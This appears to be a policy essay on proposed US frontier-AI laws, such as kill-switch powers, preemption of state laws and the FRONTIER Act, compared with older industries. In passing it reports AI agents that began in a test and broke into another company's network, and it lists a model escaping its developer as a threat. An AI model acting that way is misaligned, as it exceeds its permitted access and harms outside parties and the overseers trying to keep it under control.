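The Kill Switch Act probably doesn't cover the breach its sponsors cited. It excludes anything that happens in "structured testing" and applies only to companies that offer the system in question to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. A court could still find that the Act applies, for two reasons. The bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and agents that are breaking into another company are no longer in one. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part alongside the unreleased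 model, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. But an emergency law shouldn't depend on a court accepting either argument. Lieu could fix this by ending the exemption as soon as a model affects anyone outside the test.

Anthropic's draft would let a judge halt a model's use as well as its release, and one of the three dangers it covers is a model escaping from its developer. Whether "use" includes testing depends on wording that isn't public. Either way, the damage at Hugging Face would have been too small for a judge to act under the draft.

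As reported, the Senate draft's power to block applies to releases, so it would come too late to prevent an accident during testing. The duty of care might help if the final text covers how a company tests its products as well as how it designs them.

Jayapal's framework has a similar weakness, because it requires approval only for release. Its other provisions could reach further, since chartered companies would have a legal duty to identify and prevent systemic risks, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. A bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes further on this point than any of the five. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that it would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public.

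### What would happen to state laws

Preemption has held up federal legislation more than the emergency powers have. In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026), and a month later he followed with an executive order. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws on AI developers' liability and not to create a new regulator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026).

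Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have turned the main provisions of California's, New York's and Illinois' frontier laws into federal standards that state attorneys general could enforce, according to a question-and-answer sheet from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). In exchange, it would have overridden other state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

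The FRONTIER Act would preempt less state law. It would bar new state duties on developers in only three areas, and it would preserve generally applicable laws and laws protecting minors. California's nuisance suit against OpenAI relies on generally applicable laws, so the bill would probably still allow such suits. In the three areas, the federal rules would also be stricter than California's in most respects.

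States would mainly lose the ability to respond later if the federal rules become outdated or an administration declines to enforce them. Enforcement would depend heavily on a new under secretary of commerce. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the work due from this official within 180 days, including writing most of the regulations and setting up channels for confidential incident reports. If the office falls behind, states couldn't write new rules of their own.

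Trahan has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Lieu, who becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, has said he would reject a federal law that stops states from setting stricter rules. He is drafting a separate bill on testing and audits, and he also wants the Kill Switch Act passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. That act may be easier to pass because it largely avoids the dispute over state law. The Senate talks face a different obstacle, since Thune and Cruz will lose control of the agenda when Democrats take the majority.

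### The charge of regulatory capture

Kahn reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, the company exaggerates the danger of AI to win rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that it spares those rivals. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, says it covers only a handful of companies and leaves startups alone. That is largely true. Any company that trains a model above the computing threshold would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents, but only those that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need a safety framework and an annual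 audit. Even if compliance cost $50 million a year, the three-year total of $150 million would add at most 15% to the AI spending of any company with those extra duties. Some challengers would find that painful, but few companies able to raise $1 billion would give up because of it.

Events in June also count against Sacks's theory that Anthropic was spreading fear for profit, because its warnings helped to justify shutting off its best product. Anthropic may still have had that motive and misjudged how the government would respond.

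Capture can also produce rules that are too weak, and there is more reason to suspect that here. Anthropic's draft would protect the company from another order like June's by requiring a judge's consent and excluding every other agency, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic can answer that its competitors would get the same protection, and that court approval is an ordinary safeguard against abuse of power. Both points are fair, but legislators should still check whether the government could ever prove the required level of harm in time.

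The FRONTIER Act has similar weaknesses. Developers would choose their own verifiers, and people harmed by a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The main risk for a careless verifier would be losing its licence, though government auditors would report every year on whether verifiers remained independent of the industry.

Officials could also raise the computing threshold that brings a model under the Act, but only Congress could lower it if training became more efficient.

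## What older industries show

None of these bills is law yet, so researchers can't compare developers with and without such rules. They also can't observe how OpenAI would have responded to the same accident without the lawsuits and headlines. In older industries, they can compare hundreds of companies, or a place that changed its rules with places that didn't. Some of the results, including one of the most famous, are disputed.

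### What companies lose when they harm strangers

If customers mainly protect themselves, a company should lose little business for harming people it doesn't trade with. Pollution is a good test because the people downstream of a factory are seldom its customers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, compared polluters' losses in market value with their fines, damages and clean-up costs. They found that the two were similar in size, so lost reputation explained little or none of the loss in market value.

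*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, describes a study of 478 violations from 1980 to 2000. A company's shares fell by 1.69% on average when the press first reported an allegation. For 148 cases, the researchers also had figures on penalties, which averaged 2.26% of the company's market value. They compared this with an average share loss of only 0.62%. (Karpoff's later survey of the field gives 1.00%, which is also below the average penalty.) When they left out cases that the press first reported at settlement, about a fifth of the share loss looked reputational, but they couldn't distinguish that fifth from zero.

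The original cases came from a single newspaper and predated social media. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis and extended it to newer cases. It again found no significant reputational penalty on average. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the value of the companies paying them.

Companies that mislead their own investors fare much worse. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 companies that US authorities pursued for false accounts from 1978 to 2002. These companies lost an average of 38% of their market value when the news came out. Part of that loss was a correction, because exaggerated assets had inflated the share price. For 384 of the companies, the researchers could subtract the correction and the legal penalties, and they counted the rest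 as lost reputation.

| Part of the loss | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of the inflated price | $37.4bn | About 25% |
| Fines and class-action settlements | $13.6bn | About 9% |
| Lost reputation | $101.5bn | About 67% |

Lost reputation cost these companies about seven and a half times as much as the legal penalties. The loss was larger for companies that rely more on promises no court enforces, as Klein and Leffler's theory predicts. But "lost reputation" is whatever loss remains after subtracting the other two figures, so it includes any errors in them, as well as the cost of new controls and managers' time. The sample also leaves out companies that escaped detection, so it is much better evidence of what happens to a company after discovery than of how well the fear of discovery deters fraud.

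The difference between the two results makes sense if business partners care about how a company will treat them. An investor who learns that a company lied about its profits expects it to lie again, and wants better terms before lending it money. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, give the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The dumping harms fishermen downstream but not the company's customers, who still get good metal. But a company that falsifies its pollution records may also look dishonest to customers, and neighbours can make its next plant harder to build.

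The studies of polluters and false accounts are not perfectly comparable, because they differ in more than who was harmed. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examined both kinds of harm under one British system. Until 2011, British financial regulators announced a case only after they had finished it and set the penalty, so investors usually learned everything at once. The study used 40 of 341 announcements, chosen because they allowed a clean measurement.

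| Average, as a share of company value | Customers or investors harmed (26 cases) | Third parties harmed (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share price | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fines and compensation | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None (a gain of 0.43%, not statistically significant) |

Fourteen cases are too few to prove that firms suffer no reputational loss when they harm third parties, and the uncertainty range around that estimate includes a loss of more than 1%. When the researchers added less reliable cases, for a total of 80, the difference was smaller but in the same direction. They concluded in a VoxEU column that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are third parties.

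Larger fines help only if regulators impose them. Shimshack and Ward (2005) estimated that a fine for water pollution reduced violations statewide by about two-thirds, which suggests that it also deterred other plants. Warnings and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. But *Profiting from Pollution*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, draws on hundreds of emissions violations to argue that the US Environmental Protection Agency doesn't punish polluters effectively. It measures the agency against its own policy, under which a penalty should at least remove any significant gain from breaking the law.

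The damage an accident does to a frontier developer's reputation depends largely on whether customers see a risk to themselves. The break-in at Hugging Face gave OpenAI's business customers a reason to worry about their own networks. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, other customers learn nothing bad about the product, and some may be impressed by it. A reputational loss of 2.31% would have cost Anthropic about $35 billion at its offer price, though larger companies in the British study lost a smaller proportion. The older figures are a poor guide to catastrophes, because a disaster that killed thousands could frighten customers, staff and legislators even if the product worked perfectly for everyone who bought it.

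### Chemical companies and nuclear operators police themselves

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with the plant. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. The public didn't distinguish between companies, except for people living within a few miles of a plant. Chemical companies therefore had the kind of shared reputation that Tirole analysed, and a good reason to improve one another's conduct.

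In 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. A company could satisfy the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by their chief executive. No outsider had to check these reports. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

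Supporters expected peer pressure and shared expertise to be enough. The danger was that careless companies would join to look respectable, or that members would adopt the codes only on paper. King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic releases that federal law requires plants to report, and found that members reduced their releases more slowly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, 2013) later compared similar plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that participation raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

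Companies chose whether to join, so something else about the members could explain part of these results. Toxic releases also don't measure the programme's effects on accidents or workers' safety. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) carried the industry's reply that it had since modernised its management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. King himself later described better results in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, including evidence that participants had become more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste. He also found that the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices by making the public less worried, which benefits shareholders whether or not the plants are safer.

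American nuclear operators built a stricter scheme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends its own inspectors into plants and shows chief executives how their plants compare with others.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The company itself | INPO's inspectors |
| Who can punish a poor performer | The association, which had expelled nobody | The federal nuclear regulator, which can close a plant |
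| Role of insurers | None in the programme | The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and uses its ratings in setting premiums |

King and Lenox note that INPO twice revealed its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Federal law also makes operators share liability. If damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, every operator must contribute, with a cap of more than $100 million per reactor. This arrangement resembles the mutual insurer that Trout proposes for AI.

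Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the decades after INPO began, but the evidence that INPO contributed to the decline is weaker than the evidence against early Responsible Care. Every American nuclear operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The regulator also tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience.

The White House accord, which has no penalties, looks more like Responsible Care than INPO. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists free riding among the main problems of such schemes, since one member's failure harms the whole industry. Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, which helped INPO, but it lacks a regulator that could act on a bad inspection. Its developers also compete for customers, whereas most nuclear operators in the 1980s were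 local monopolies and lost no customers by helping another utility run its reactor safely. An AI developer that shares its safety methods may help a rival release first.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared the county with the rest of California. They found that inspection scores rose, restaurants' revenue began to depend on their grades, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. They concluded that restaurants had become cleaner, because customers switching to cleaner restaurants could explain only part of the fall. The study became a standard argument for compulsory disclosure, since the county had apparently prevented illness by giving customers better information.

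Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the fall in illness in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. When they used more hospital records, added illnesses that doctors must report, and corrected problems in the original data and method, the effect disappeared. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began, so illness there was unusually high and would have fallen anyway. As a check, the researchers applied the original test to other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading, and found the same apparent effect.

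This removes the best evidence that the grades prevented illness, though it doesn't show that diners ignored them or that disclosure never works. Higher inspection scores alone aren't enough to show that the grades prevented illness, because a restaurant can learn what inspectors look for, and an inspector may hesitate to leave a restaurant one point short of an A.

Legislators should be similarly careful with AI safety reports. A developer's scores on published tests could improve every year without its models becoming safer, which would falsely reassure customers. Restaurants are also an easy case for disclosure, because the person who reads the grade is the one who would get ill, and anyone can understand an A. A report on a frontier model is much harder to understand, and the people at risk may not be choosing a model at all. The readers best able to use it may be regulators, insurers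 and business customers with their own experts.

### What approval of new drugs costs and prevents

Since 1938, American companies have needed clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She kept asking for better evidence of its safety, partly because of reports of nerve damage. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects, harming more than 10,000 children worldwide but only about 17 in the United States, where the company had distributed it for trials. Neither Kelsey nor the company had foreseen the birth defects, but she could keep the drug off the market because the company had to prove it was safe.

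In 1962 Congress began requiring drug makers to prove that new drugs work, not only that they are safe. Peltzman (1973) reported in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that the number of new drugs then fell from about 40 a year to about 16. He estimated that patients lost more from having fewer new drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones. But the number of new drugs also fell in Britain, though less sharply, so the American law probably caused only part of the decline. His estimate also concerns only the requirement to prove that drugs work, so it provides little evidence about the effects of the older safety requirement.

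Better evidence on delay comes from 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to meet deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the years lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons was 56,000. If these estimates are right, the FDA had been too slow, and more staff helped. The deadlines may still have done some harm. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, though FDA staff disputed their data.

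Regulators also miss some dangers when they approve products. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

How strict a regulator should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the best standard of proof for different diseases. A conventional trial allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. They would allow roughly 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments, but only 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The FDA can therefore be too cautious with some drugs and too lenient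 with others.

An AI regulator could use the same reasoning and apply its strictest test only to models that might cause a catastrophe. It would also need enough staff to work quickly and a way to restrict a model whose dangers appear after release. But the FDA's figures can't be used to estimate error rates for AI, because a drug company can test its product on thousands of volunteers and count the side effects, while nobody can run a trial to see how often a model leads to a pandemic. The risks of a model may also fall on strangers rather than the users who benefit, whereas patients who benefit from a drug also bear its risks. And a ten-month review, which is normal for a drug, is longer than the lead most frontier developers have over their rivals.

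### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had most of the incentives that supporters of market discipline rely on. It had a famous name to protect, it could pay large damages, and it couldn't hide a crash. It also needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for every new model. Even so, two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both 737 MAX crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor had given it a false reading. The House transportation committee's investigation, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes how Boeing was racing to catch up with a more efficient model from Airbus. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, so it had a reason to play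 down anything new, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the employees who responded said they felt undue pressure while doing this work. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials responsible for the aircraft didn't know about the change.

The first 737 MAX crash should have prompted customers, investors or the regulator to keep the aircraft from flying. Airlines continued to fly it, and Boeing's shares closed at a record high nine days before the second crash. The FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It reminded pilots how to respond to a malfunction and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China and the EU grounded the MAX before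 the United States did. The US grounding lasted 20 months and the crisis cost Boeing around $20 billion, but the expected cost of such a mistake hadn't prevented the decisions that led to it.

The same thing could happen in AI if private verifiers depend on the developers they inspect, or if employees check a model on the government's behalf while their employer is racing a rival. A regulator needs its own experts, and developers should have to report changes made to a model after testing. The quick decisions in China and Europe are also an argument against giving one agency sole power to act.

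Commercial flying has become extremely safe under the same general system, so one failure doesn't show that certification is useless. Market pressure was also weaker than it might be in AI. Airbus had a waiting list of several years, so airlines couldn't easily replace their Boeings, whereas many businesses can change AI suppliers quickly. But responsibility was easier to assign in aviation, because investigators had wreckage and flight recorders and knew who had built the aircraft.

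### Paying companies to be safe

Some people would rather reward careful companies than punish careless ones. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) uses the car industry as its main example. In 1956 Ford advertised safety and offered seat belts for $9 extra, but the campaign gave it no competitive advantage. Three years later Volvo introduced the three-point belt, let other manufacturers use the design, and went on to build a very successful brand around safety. Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, thinks AI developers could do the same if governments made safety more profitable.

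He proposes four kinds of reward:

- tax credits for safety research
- tax credits for customers who choose certified AI services
- advantages in government purchasing, together with patent rules that let developers earn royalties while rivals use their safety inventions
- public awards and rankings.

These measures need less political support than a ban, and Congress could combine them with binding rules. Arbel's closest precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies incentives to work on rare diseases. The companies already had money, but the law changed what they spent it on, and hundreds of treatments followed. Arbel sees a similar problem at OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time and, by his account, provided only 1% to 2%.

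The car example is limited evidence because Ford and Volvo are only two companies, and they differed in much more than their seat belts. The belt also protected the people who had paid for it, and even they often didn't want it. In the early 1980s, when almost every American car had belts, fewer than one driver in six wore one. Use rose sharply after states began to require it in 1984. Volvo's invention saved many lives, but in the United States it took a law to put belts in every car and more laws to get people to wear them.

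Arbel's other evidence has problems too. He notes that workplaces in a federal recognition programme for safety have injury rates about 50% below their industry's average. But a workplace generally needs a below-average rate to earn the programme's highest status, so the gap partly reflects which workplaces qualify. He also presents the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as an example of safety culture developing before regulation, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was already licensing reactors when the industry founded it.

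A credit for safety research wouldn't necessarily change a release decision. It makes research cheaper, which could reduce the chance of harm, but the developer still gains by releasing first. In the invented example, the government would have to pay the company more than $0.3 billion, on the condition that it waited. If a rival closing in doubled the gain from the shortcut to $1 billion, the payment would have to exceed $0.8 billion. Developers would also have an incentive to exaggerate how much they would gain from the shortcut.

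The customer credit deals more directly with third-party harm. Arbel suggests a discount of perhaps 10% on certified services, which would give even customers who don't care about strangers a financial reason to choose a model less likely to harm other people. The certificate would have to measure safety, which is difficult because, as Arbel acknowledges, many safety benchmarks mostly track capability. A badly designed credit could therefore subsidise the most powerful models. Even under a well-designed one, a developer could give up the discount and release a dangerous model.
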